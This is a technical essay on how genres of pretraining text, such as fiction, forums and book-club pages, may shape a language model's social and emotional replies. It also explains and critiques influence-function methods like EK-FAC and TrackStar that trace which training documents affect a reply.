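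The largest bin is academic writing about science and technology, with 305 billion tokens, or 14.4% of the labelled text. Academic writing about health is second, with 82 billion. Literature crossed with Creative Writing is third, with 46.6 billion tokens (2.2%) in 10.7 million documents. Personal blogs about entertainment hold 23.9 billion. The only comment-section bin among the twenty largest is about games, with 16 billion tokens, and a model probably wouldn't learn to console people from it.

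The share of text classified as both Literature and Creative Writing is surprisingly large, given the rule that a story's topic is whatever the story is about. Perhaps many novels have no single subject, so the classifier labels them Literature. The 2.2% includes poems and lyrics and leaves out stories that the classifier filed under Social Life, Crime & Law or any other topic, so it doesn't measure the total amount of fiction in Dolma 3.

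The bins are extremely unequal in size. The hundred largest hold 72% of the tokens, while the twenty smallest together hold less than 0.01%. The smallest, Social Life crossed with Documentation, has 436 documents. The effective number of bins is one way to summarise this imbalance. If *p*ₖ is bin *k*'s share of the tokens, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, and the effective number is *e*ᴴ. It would be 576 if every bin held an equal share, but for Dolma 3 it is about 159.

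Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from every bin instead of sampling in proportion to size. This makes even small, unusual bins measurable, such as Literature crossed with Customer Support, which has about 34,000 documents. A bin's average score therefore describes a typical document, not the bin's total contribution to the model. The sample includes about one in a thousand of the documents in Literature crossed with Creative Writing.

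### Rating the narrative in each passage

A format label doesn't indicate whether a text dwells on feelings. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They used the original Dolma, a three-trillion-token predecessor of Dolma 3 that does have separate sources for Reddit and Project Gutenberg. Their dataset, NarraDolma, contains 13.3 million three-sentence passages from about 3.7 million documents and twelve sources.

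They rated each passage on eleven dimensions drawn from narrative theory. Nine use a scale from 1 (not central) to 5 (extremely central). In their examples for emotion, a man answering the phone scores 1, a woman nervous about a presentation scores 3, and a man paralysed with fear and then flooded with relief scores 5. For the other two dimensions, they judged whether one of two neighbouring events came before the other, and whether one caused the other or made it possible.

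One of the researchers rated 400 passages by hand, and two other people rated some of the same passages as a check. A language model, Gemma 4, then labelled 25,000 training passages for each of two small classifiers, which rated the rest. The table gives agreement between people, and between the classifiers and a person. The first nine rows use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and the last two use F1.

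| Dimension | What it captures | Between people | Classifier and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Events seen through one character's mind | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | A character's feelings | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Thought | A character's reasoning, beliefs and motives | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Change of state | A change in a character's condition | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Conflict | Opposition or tension | 0.77 | 0.72 |
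| Concreteness | Tangible things, described in detail | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Time | A sense of when | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Place | A sense of where | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Sensory detail | Sights, sounds, smells, touch | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Order of events | Which of two events came first | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Cause | Whether one event led to the other | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The ratings for perspective, emotion and thought, which matter most for empathy, are among the more reliable. They also have an average correlation of 0.75 with one another, so it would be hard to tell which of the three a model learns from.

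Most text scores close to 1 on all five dimensions that concern characters, from perspective to conflict, even though about three quarters of the passages had to pass a filter for narrative. Text that gives access to someone's inner life is evidently a small part of a model's training text.

Reddit and Project Gutenberg both score high on perspective and conflict, while Wikipedia scores low on both. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a corpus heavy on Reddit would amplify perspective, emotion and thought but provide little physical setting or event structure. Old books probably score high on emotion and thought too, since these closely follow perspective. Among web formats, creative writing, personal blogs, comment sections and user reviews all score high on perspective. This quality makes fiction, informal memoir and forum talk plausible sources of empathy, but it doesn't distinguish them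 from user reviews.

Scores also vary widely within each category, which the averages don't show. The researchers measured this spread on a scale where 1 means that a category varies as much as the whole corpus. The average spread was 0.96 for sources, 0.92 for topics and 0.89 for formats. Squaring these figures suggests, very roughly, that format explains a fifth of the variation and source less than a tenth. The categories that seem most relevant to empathy are the least uniform, with Reddit at 1.09 and creative writing at 1.01, compared with 0.68 for Wikipedia and 0.31 for technical documentation. In one Reddit passage, someone wants ideas for a design that symbolises growth, while in another, someone describes forgiving an abusive mother. The label "Reddit" is therefore a poor guide to what a model could learn from either passage.

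It would therefore make sense to select passages within a category, for instance to compare stories that score high on emotion with stories that score low. But these ratings measure whether a passage contains feelings, not whether anyone responds to them well, so a furious rant and a tender letter could get the same score. To find text from which models could learn to comfort people, researchers could score the corpus with a measure of supportive replies, such as the three-part scale of Sharma and colleagues, but none of these labelling projects has done so.

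### Where labels are misleading

Topic labels are easily mistaken for genre labels. WebOrganizer's Literature topic includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, so a result for the whole topic also covers philosophy essays. To test the effect of fiction, researchers should select the Creative Writing format across all topics and then read a sample of the selected text.

Another problem is that WebOrganizer gives each page a single format, while a page can contain several kinds of text. Novels and many memoirs contain a lot of dialogue, and a news article may quote a grieving father at length. Conversation therefore remains in the corpus after forums are removed, and removing novels takes out much dialogue as well as narration.

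A single label can be arbitrary for blogs. Under WebOrganizer's instructions to the labelling model, a blog gets the forum format when its comments are longer than the post. A widow's post would therefore count as a Personal Blog with five short condolences but as a Comment Section with two hundred, although the condolences are the part most relevant to comforting behaviour in both cases.

Machine-written text is a newer problem for genre sorting. WebOrganizer has no label for it, so a chatbot's story counts as Creative Writing, and a chatbot's reply pasted into a support thread counts as a comment. A tracing method could then attribute to forums a style of comfort that an earlier assistant learned in post-training. The register scheme labels machine translation, which covers 306 billion tokens of its corpus, but has no label for other machine-written text. Developers also add machine-written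 text on purpose. At least 7% of the tokens in Ettinger and colleagues' midtraining mix for OLMo 3 are synthetic reasoning, including traces from the assistant models QwQ and Gemini.

The amount of a genre in a labelled corpus may differ from the amount a model saw, because developers filter web text for quality and different filters keep different mixes of genres. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, a filter for educational value reduced the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 1.3%. Another filter, which selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 5.4%. Two models trained on the same crawl could therefore differ about fourfold in their exposure to stories.

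Developers also repeat the documents they rate most highly. OLMo 3's training mix contains about 3.87 billion documents, but only 1.26 billion of them are distinct, so the average document appears about three times. Matlin and colleagues removed the copies before counting, so their 2.2% for Literature crossed with Creative Writing is a share of distinct text. If every document in that genre appeared only once in the training mix, the genre's share of the mix would be about 0.7%. If each appeared six times, it would be about 4.3%. An experiment that removes the genre has to remove every copy, and one that replaces it has to match its total amount in the mix, including copies.

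## Estimating each document's influence with gradients

Genre labels describe the text a model was trained on, but don't show which parts of it shaped a given behaviour. Retraining the model without each document in turn would measure this directly, but is impractical because Dolma 3 has more than a billion distinct documents. Influence functions instead estimate the result of that retraining from the gradients of a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

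### From a document's weight to a reply's probability

Suppose the corpus has *N* documents. Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on document *z*. Ideally, training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over the corpus:

*J*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ)

Now give one document, *z*, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ*(ε), which minimise *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Setting ε to 1/*N* adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/*N* removes the document. The derivation then takes four steps:

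1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. So ∇*J*(θ*) = 0 before the change, and ∇*J*(θ*(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ*(ε)) = 0 after it.
2. Call the shift in the parameters Δ = θ*(ε) − θ*. When the shift is small, the gradient of *J* changes by about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* gives how fast the slope for parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* increases. The document's own gradient barely changes, so the second equation becomes *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ*) ≈ 0.
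3. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ*). This is where the inverse Hessian comes from.
4. Let the query *q* be a user's message with the reply to explain, so that its loss is the negative log-probability of the reply. The shift changes this loss by about ∇*L*(*q*, θ*) · Δ.

Writing *g*(*q*) and *g*(*z*) for the two gradients, the change in the query's loss is −ε*g*(*q*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*). The influence score is this expression without the −ε:

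*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the reply more probable. When the target is a pair of replies, such as the supportive and dismissive ones about the dog, the score is the supportive reply's score minus the dismissive reply's.

A model with one parameter shows what the inverse does. Near its minimum, *J* is a valley with curvature *h*, and the shift is −ε*g*/*h*, so the same push moves the parameter less in a steeper valley. In a model with many parameters, the rest of the corpus constrains the parameters along steep directions, so a single document can't move them much that way.

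### A toy case with two documents

Suppose a model has two parameters and the curvature is 1 in every direction, so a document's score is the dot product of its gradient and the query gradient. The query gradient is (1, 2), document A's gradient is (2, 1), and document B's is (−1, 3). A scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and B scores 1×(−1) + 2×3 = 5, so B ranks first.

But B's gradient is also longer, at about 3.16 compared with 2.24 for A. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the document's and the query's gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.80 for A and 0.71 for B. A now ranks first because its gradient is closer in direction to the query's.

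Curvature can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the valley is four times as steep for the first parameter as for the second:

| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Dot product, corrected for curvature | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| Cosine, corrected for curvature | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The corrected dot product estimates the effect of removing a document, and these estimates can be summed to estimate the effect of removing a whole genre. The cosine measures how closely a document's gradient aligns with the query's, regardless of the gradient's size. This keeps a long, odd document from ranking first for every query, but summing cosines over a genre does not estimate the effect of removing it.

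### The approximation of Grosse and colleagues

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 billion billion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point. Developers stop training well before that, so the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the inverse may not exist.

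*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the research behind Anthropic's results on the shutdown reply, dealt with both problems and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It replaced *H* with *G* + λ*I*. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, *G*, treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, so its curvature is never negative. The damping term, λ*I*, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse.

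With this replacement, the score instead estimates how the finished model would change if one document were given more weight and the model had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this local estimate to miss large reorganisations during training. If stories mattered mainly by helping the model form its first representations of other minds early in training, scores from the finished model could miss that effect.

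The researchers used EK-FAC to make *G* small enough to invert. It treats the layers as independent and covers only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the model that process each token separately and hold most of its parameters. In a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, the exact block of *G* has *MP* rows. EK-FAC approximates this block using an *M*-by-*M* table of how the inputs vary together and a *P*-by-*P* table for the gradients at the outputs. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, two tables of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then measures how much the gradients actually vary along each direction defined by the two tables and uses this to correct its estimate of the curvature.

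Computing the documents' gradients for the whole corpus still takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One keeps only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the query, so it misses documents that influence a reply without resembling it. The other compresses the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and each document can be compared with all of them at once. Even with these shortcuts, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

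They also found that a passage has almost no influence when the phrases related to the reply come before those related to the prompt. In a support thread, the distress usually comes before the comfort. A memoir that opens with a friend's kindness and only later explains the death might score close to zero. This sensitivity to order may reflect how these models learn rather than an error in the scores, but either way it favours some genres over others.

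### TRAK and TrackStar

EK-FAC keeps gradients at full size, so researchers with a new query have to compute every document's gradient again. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this with random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers. The result is a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves dot products between gradients. Researchers can store these lists and reuse them for any query. TRAK also estimates curvature from the lists by measuring how strongly their entries vary together across documents.

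Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that TRAK worked poorly on a large collection. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant document always comes top and 0.5 if it always comes second. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentences from about 300 candidates for each fact, and 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. Their own method, TrackStar, transforms every gradient as follows:

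*G*(*z*) = *R*⁻¹ᐟ² *P* (*g*(*z*) / √*V*)

- **Optimiser correction (√*V*):** *V* holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter, which the training software tracks anyway. Dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the score.
- **Random projection (*P*):** For their largest model, this table turns 8 billion numbers into 65,536. The stored index for 365 million passages still takes up 87 terabytes.
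- **Preconditioning (*R*⁻¹ᐟ²):** *R* estimates the curvature that remains after projection. Applying half of the correction to the query and half to the document gives the full inverse in their product.
- **Unit normalisation:** TrackStar divides each *G*(*z*) by its length, so the final score is a cosine.

*R* is a weighted mixture of one estimate from the training documents and one from the queries. The second estimate reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. This helps when researchers trace facts, but when they trace comfort it could suppress the behaviour they want to study, because warmth may be the main thing that replies to distressed users have in common. Adding unrelated conversations to the queries used for *R* should reduce this risk.

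### Shared wording and influence

OLMoTrace, which finds stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, doesn't use gradients. Neither does BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by how many words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Neither method examines the model, so both would return the same documents whether or not the model had learned anything from them.

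Chang and colleagues measured the mismatch between how much wording a passage shares with a fact and how much it influences the model. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and searched the whole 160-billion-token corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they recorded the rank of the first passage that stated it. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

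| Method | Rank of a passage stating the fact (1 is best) | Gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages influenced the model two and a half times as much. Many of TrackStar's passages mention only one of the names in the fact, which perhaps strengthens the model's general expectation of that answer. If the same holds for condolences, a thread containing "so sorry for your loss" may not be the text that most increases the model's chance of producing that phrase.

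The second measurement favours gradient methods, though. One training step on a passage changes the answer's probability by an amount that depends on the dot product of the passage's and the answer's gradients, which is close to what these methods compute. The measurement shows which passages would push the finished model towards the answer, but not which ones taught it the answer earlier.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

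Yu and colleagues, whose tests on invented facts showed how redundancy hides the right documents, also found a partial fix. They replaced the ordinary loss, whose gradient almost vanishes on confident predictions, with −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the token's probability. The new gradient points in the same direction but doesn't shrink, so at a probability of 0.99 it is a hundred times as large as the ordinary one. They also scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens, because the evidence for a fact is usually in a few words.

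In one test with fifty documents per fact and many decoys, the plain dot product found 1% of the right documents. Either change alone raised this to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. The new loss also helped in a test on real facts, in which the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

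The new loss looks promising for tracing condolences, since it restores the weight of stock phrases that a fully trained assistant already predicts. Scoring only the top tokens may help less, because kindness in a story can be spread over a whole scene. In the paper's experiments, a task about following rules needed more tokens than one about simple facts.

Other methods change what the gradients measure:

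- *Concept Influence* (2026) treats the behaviour as any smooth function of the model, which allows a target such as the strength of a trait inside it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, report its main result: the usual loss-based target finds documents tied to generic features of the query, while a concept-based one finds the trait more directly. A persona vector for warmth could serve as such a target.
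- *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards a reply and another away from it, then ranks documents by how much their loss differs between the copies. This needs no gradient for each document. But it ranks by the absolute difference, which treats a document that discourages comfort like one that encourages it.
- MAGIC and SOURCE follow the course of training instead of relying only on its end point. They promise a closer match to real removal, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they don't scale well to many queries.

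### Replies from the Assistant, documents from the base model

The comforting reply comes from the Assistant, but the pretraining documents shaped the base model, which may continue a message about a dead dog as a blog post instead of answering it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with questions about mathematics and facts. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They computed the document gradients and the curvature on the base models, then used versions trained to follow instructions to generate the answers and compute the query gradients. Matlin and colleagues did the same for OLMo 3.

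A full calculation would need one more term. Reweighting a document shifts the base model's parameters, and post-training then carries that shift into the Assistant. If a matrix *C* describes how post-training transforms a small shift, the score should be:

*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *C* *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*q*) comes from the Assistant, and *H* and *g*(*z*) come from the base model. Both teams in effect set *C* to the identity matrix, which leaves every shift unchanged. If post-training instead doubled shifts in the first parameter and halved those in the second, the scores in the toy case with equal curvature would be 5 for document A and 1 for document B, rather than 4 and 5.

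This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic if post-training mostly teaches a model to present what it can already do. It is riskier for comfort, because developers train directly for tone. OLMo 3's assistant also went through preference training and reinforcement learning, while Ruis and colleagues studied models with supervised fine-tuning only. Computing the query gradients on the base model as well takes little compute and would show whether the same genres rank highest. Matlin and colleagues computed base-model scores as a calibration, but their reported results all use the mixed arrangement.

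Computing resources also limit the number of queries. Ranking all the pretraining documents for a single query takes about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents and scored them against all their queries together. Memory restricted them to about 80 queries, which is few for studying emotional support, because the queries would have to cover bereavement, job loss, illness and quarrels, in both polite and blunt wording.

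### Do the scores find the right documents?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets and checked whether the top-scoring training example belonged to the same category as the query. One dataset had 1,000 sentences labelled with five emotions. On Llama 2, three gradient methods picked an example with the right emotion 27% to 33% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common emotions. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on the query and the training example, did so 88.5% of the time.

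The gradient methods scored 94% or more on arithmetic with both models. They also found harmful examples when these made up half of the training set, but when the share was 8%, their accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%. Supportive exchanges probably make up far less than 8% of a pretraining corpus.

Counting an example as influential because it shares a category favours methods that look for similarity. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on each method's selections, and the similarity method's selections again worked better for emotion and grammar. They offered three explanations:

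1. Damping can swamp the curvature. If *H* contains little information, the inverse of *H* + λ*I* is nearly the same in every direction, and the expensive correction does almost nothing.
2. The gradients are unstable because nobody knows whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum.
3. Changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13. The first raised its rate of harmful answers by about 91 percentage points and the second by 0.24.

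The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is less convincing than the others. An influence score depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance, so two moves of equal length can easily have different effects.

Later results were more mixed. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on three practical tasks, and no single method was best on all of them. For tracing facts, they changed names in the supporting documents so that methods could rely less on shared words. The gradient cosine then found 49% of the supporting documents on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 38% for internal similarity and 31% for BM25. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient cosine and internal similarity tied at about 63%.

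Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, Jiao and colleagues added decoys in which a user makes an unsafe request and the assistant refuses. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| Method | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Internal similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
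| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The tracing methods evidently responded to the style of the exchange as much as to what the assistant did in it. This is a serious problem for tracing comfort, because a thread in which strangers mock a grieving user resembles one in which they console him. Sensitivity to style may also explain why internal similarity did so well for Li and colleagues, whose correct examples looked like the queries. It did poorly throughout when Yu and colleagues phrased their queries differently from the documents.

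These tests mostly used fine-tuning. The best evidence on pretraining is from Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026). They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus every sentence they could find with a certain property, and kept only the queries that the second model got wrong. They then checked whether each method ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential for those queries. The best method found them 86% of the time for phrases such as "there are few cars", about half of the time for two other grammatical patterns, 30% of the time for matching "himself" to "the boy", and at most 35% of the time for facts.

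Many of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model predict "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Across 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences *without* the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Ruis and colleagues likewise found that removing fine-tuning documents with high EK-FAC scores worsened a 7-billion-parameter model's performance more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity.

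Influence scores can help identify which documents matter, but they are a poor guide to how much each one matters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies found only a weak match between influence estimates and what happens when researchers reweight or filter the data. There are also so many methods that someone who wanted to attribute a model's empathy to novels could probably find one that supported that conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about this kind of selection and advises against relying on a single type of method.

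### Why averaging over a genre leaves the bias

Matlin and colleagues consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they average them over each of WebOrganizer's 576 bins. For bin *k*, with documents *D*ₖ and queries *Q*, the average is:

*s̄*ₖ = (1/|*D*ₖ|) Σ (1/|*Q*|) Σ *s*(*j*, *q*)

The outer sum runs over the documents *j* in the bin, the inner sum runs over the queries, and *s*(*j*, *q*) is the score for one document and query. Each document's score can be treated as the sum of its true influence, an error shared by the whole genre, and an error that varies randomly between documents. Averaging reduces the random errors because they partly cancel, but it leaves the shared error unchanged. If the random errors typically have size 1, they contribute an error of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, to the average over 10,000 documents.

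Suppose novels and forum replies both have a true average influence of 0.02, but the method adds 0.05 to every forum reply because it is short. The measured averages will be about 0.02 for novels and 0.07 for forum replies, each give or take 0.01. The gap is three and a half times its own margin of error, so it would seem real even though the method created it. With a million documents in each bin, that ratio would be ten times as large, and the gap would still be an error. Recomputing the averages on random resamples of the documents, as Matlin and colleagues do, shows how much random error remains but can't reveal an error shared by all the documents in a genre.

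Document length can distort influence scores. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to unit normalisation, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text. The same effect could favour one-line condolences over chapters. Chang and colleagues found that long, irrelevant passages often came top without normalisation.

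Other shared errors are harder to see. A query formatted as a conversation may raise the scores of all forum threads simply because they have a similar layout. Redundancy lowers scores too. If a genre's documents all have the same effect on the model, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each scores close to zero. Their average is then also close to zero, even if removing all of them would change the model a great deal. Every score also comes from the same trained model, so if that training run happened to be influenced unusually strongly by memoirs, correcting for it would require a second run rather than more documents.

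Researchers can cancel some of these errors by comparing documents of equal length, or by subtracting the score for a dismissive reply from the score for a supportive one. Sindlinger and colleagues needed such a contrast for two of their four grammatical patterns, because the correct sentence alone did not bring up the right documents. Matlin and colleagues subtract each bin's standardised score on science questions from its score on social ones, which removes anything that raises or lowers both scores equally. The subtraction does not remove errors that affect only the social questions. If stories score highly just because the social questions are written as little stories, fiction will still appear influential, and researchers would have to remove the stories to find out whether it is.

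## What influence scores show about social and emotional reasoning

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to connect social reasoning with kinds of pretraining text. A first version appeared under a different title in June 2026, and COLM, a conference on language models, has since accepted the study. It does not measure how well models comfort people, but it compares stories, personal pages and forum threads with the rest of a real pretraining corpus, so it is the best available evidence on whether any of these genres is especially important.

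### Four tests and 576 kinds of text

A list of the text that helps with social questions would mean little by itself, since the same text might help with any question. The researchers therefore used four multiple-choice tests, which differ in subject and in whether they mainly require reasoning or knowledge:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | SocialIQA (10,000 questions) | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077) |
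| **Science** | ARC-Challenge (1,172) | MMLU STEM (3,018) |

MMLU consists of exam questions in academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of harder school science questions. In a SocialIQA question from Sap and colleagues, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to say why. (The answer is that Jordan doesn't want anyone else to hear.)

For each test, the researchers averaged the gradients of the correct answers over all the questions. They then used TrackStar to compare this average with the gradients of 5,678,621 sampled documents, which cover all 576 of WebOrganizer's bins. The whole project used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one H200, a chip for AI data centres. Computing the documents' gradients took 20,000 of those hours.

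The last step was to average the scores in each bin and put the results for each test on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the bins. A bin at +2 is two standard deviations above the average bin. A bin at 0 has average influence, which is not necessarily zero influence.

### Social questions have a different profile

Each test has a profile of 576 numbers, and the researchers compared the profiles by correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two tests have the same pattern of high and low bins, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. SocialIQA's profile had a correlation of 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. The other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Captions in the paper's first version give the bottom of that range as 0.53, which fits a summary statistic in its appendix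 better. Even 0.53 is well above SocialIQA's highest correlation with any of the other tests.

SocialIQA resembles MMLU Social Sciences less than it resembles any other test, even though both cover social subjects, so subject matter alone can't explain the similarities between tests. The text that helps a model pass a sociology exam is evidently different from the text that helps it work out why someone acted as they did.

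The differences are easiest to see by format. Documentation (technical manuals and similar writing) is the top format for every test except SocialIQA, with average scores between +1.97 and +2.40. For SocialIQA, the top format is Customer Support at +1.07, followed by Documentation at +0.44 and FAQ pages at +0.35. News articles are at or near the bottom for all four tests.

The topics Literature and Social Life score above average for SocialIQA and below average for the other tests. Creative Writing, the main format for fiction, scores near neutral, with no clear difference between SocialIQA and the other tests. The formats that contain most memoir and forum talk (Nonfiction Writing, Personal Blog and Comment Section) are in neither the top three nor the bottom three for SocialIQA, so they must score between −0.38 and +0.35.

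Literature helps while stories don't, which seems odd. A single bin could explain this more simply than the first version of the study does, which suggests that social reasoning "aligns more strongly with complex literary and narrative content".

### The bin that scored sixteen

The bin that crosses Literature with Customer Support has an influence score of +16.0 for SocialIQA, far above any other bin. Its scores are negative for MMLU Social Sciences (−7.3), MMLU STEM (−5.8) and ARC-Challenge (−1.9). Matlin and colleagues describe its contents as short book-club questions and answers, and the average document is 245 words long. The bin contains almost no novels.

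This bin has a large effect on the summary figures. Literature's average score is 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, the largest such gap for any topic. A topic's score is the average over its 24 formats, so the book-club bin alone contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24, or about 0.75, of that gap. Across the other 23 formats, the average gap is only about 0.17. Without this bin, Customer Support's score would also fall from +1.07 to about +0.42, roughly level with Documentation.

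The bin's effect on the correlations is smaller but still large. Because the 576 bin scores have a standard deviation of 1, their squares add up to 576, and this bin supplies 16², or 256, of that total. It therefore accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to about 0.35, which is still well below those tests' correlations with one another. SocialIQA would still be different from the other tests, but the finding that literature makes it different would mostly no longer hold.

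It also weakens the study's conclusion that the split between social and science questions is sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The main figures behind that conclusion are the largest topic gaps, 0.91 for the reasoning tests and 0.63 for the knowledge tests. Without the book-club pages, the largest gap for reasoning would be 0.67, for Travel, which leans towards science.

The result for Social Life is more reliable than the result for Literature. Social Life's average score is 0.59 higher for SocialIQA than for the other three tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.85. The interval for Literature is much wider, at 0.01 to 2.94, because the estimate depends heavily on whether the resampling includes one particular bin.

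Book-club pages may score so high because they contain the same sort of question as SocialIQA, such as why a character lied to her sister. The word counts don't fit this explanation very well, since the pages contain many instances of "you" and relatively few of "he", "she" and "they". They seem to be written more to the reader than about characters. Another possibility is that the pages are unusually alike. The gradients of varied documents point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, whereas those of near-identical pages add up. This would explain why the bin is strongly positive for one test and strongly negative for two others. Nobody has tested either explanation.

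### The words in the high-scoring text

After the scoring, Matlin and colleagues also counted pronouns, words about mental states and other features in every bin to describe the text the scoring had identified. Of SocialIQA's top twenty bins, ten contain interpersonal or personal writing, and ten contain manuals, legal notices, tables and other formal text. This table shows six of the twenty. The pronoun and mental-state columns give counts per 1,000 words, and the last column gives emotional language relative to the average bin, in standard deviations.

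| Rank | Bin | Words per document | "You" | "He", "she", "they" | Mental-state words | Emotional language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literature × Customer Support | 245 | 33.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | +0.13 |
| 2 | Industrial × Documentation | 5,738 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.89 |
| 3 | Health × Documentation | 7,473 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.30 |
| 9 | Social Life × Q&A Forum | 1,148 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 15.6 | +2.44 |
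| 10 | Social Life × About (Personal) | 508 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 10.4 | +1.24 |
| 14 | Home & Hobbies × Creative Writing | 870 | 10.4 | 45.5 | 8.2 | +1.10 |

The ninth-ranked bin, questions and answers about family, friends and relationships, is the closest match to the forum text people credit for a model's empathy. Its rate of mental-state words is three times the corpus average of 5.1. Personal profiles rank tenth. The only fiction bin in the top twenty combines Home & Hobbies with Creative Writing. Home & Hobbies includes pets, so stories about pets may be among the more useful fiction for SocialIQA.

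The top-ranked bins are harder to explain in terms of empathy. The book-club pages contain only slightly more emotional language than average, and the next two bins are manuals that hardly mention people. Industrial documentation is also the top bin for each of the other three tests. It may help a model with multiple-choice questions of any kind, or the method may overrate it. Either way, its high rank is not evidence that models learn about feelings from it.

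### A high score on very little text

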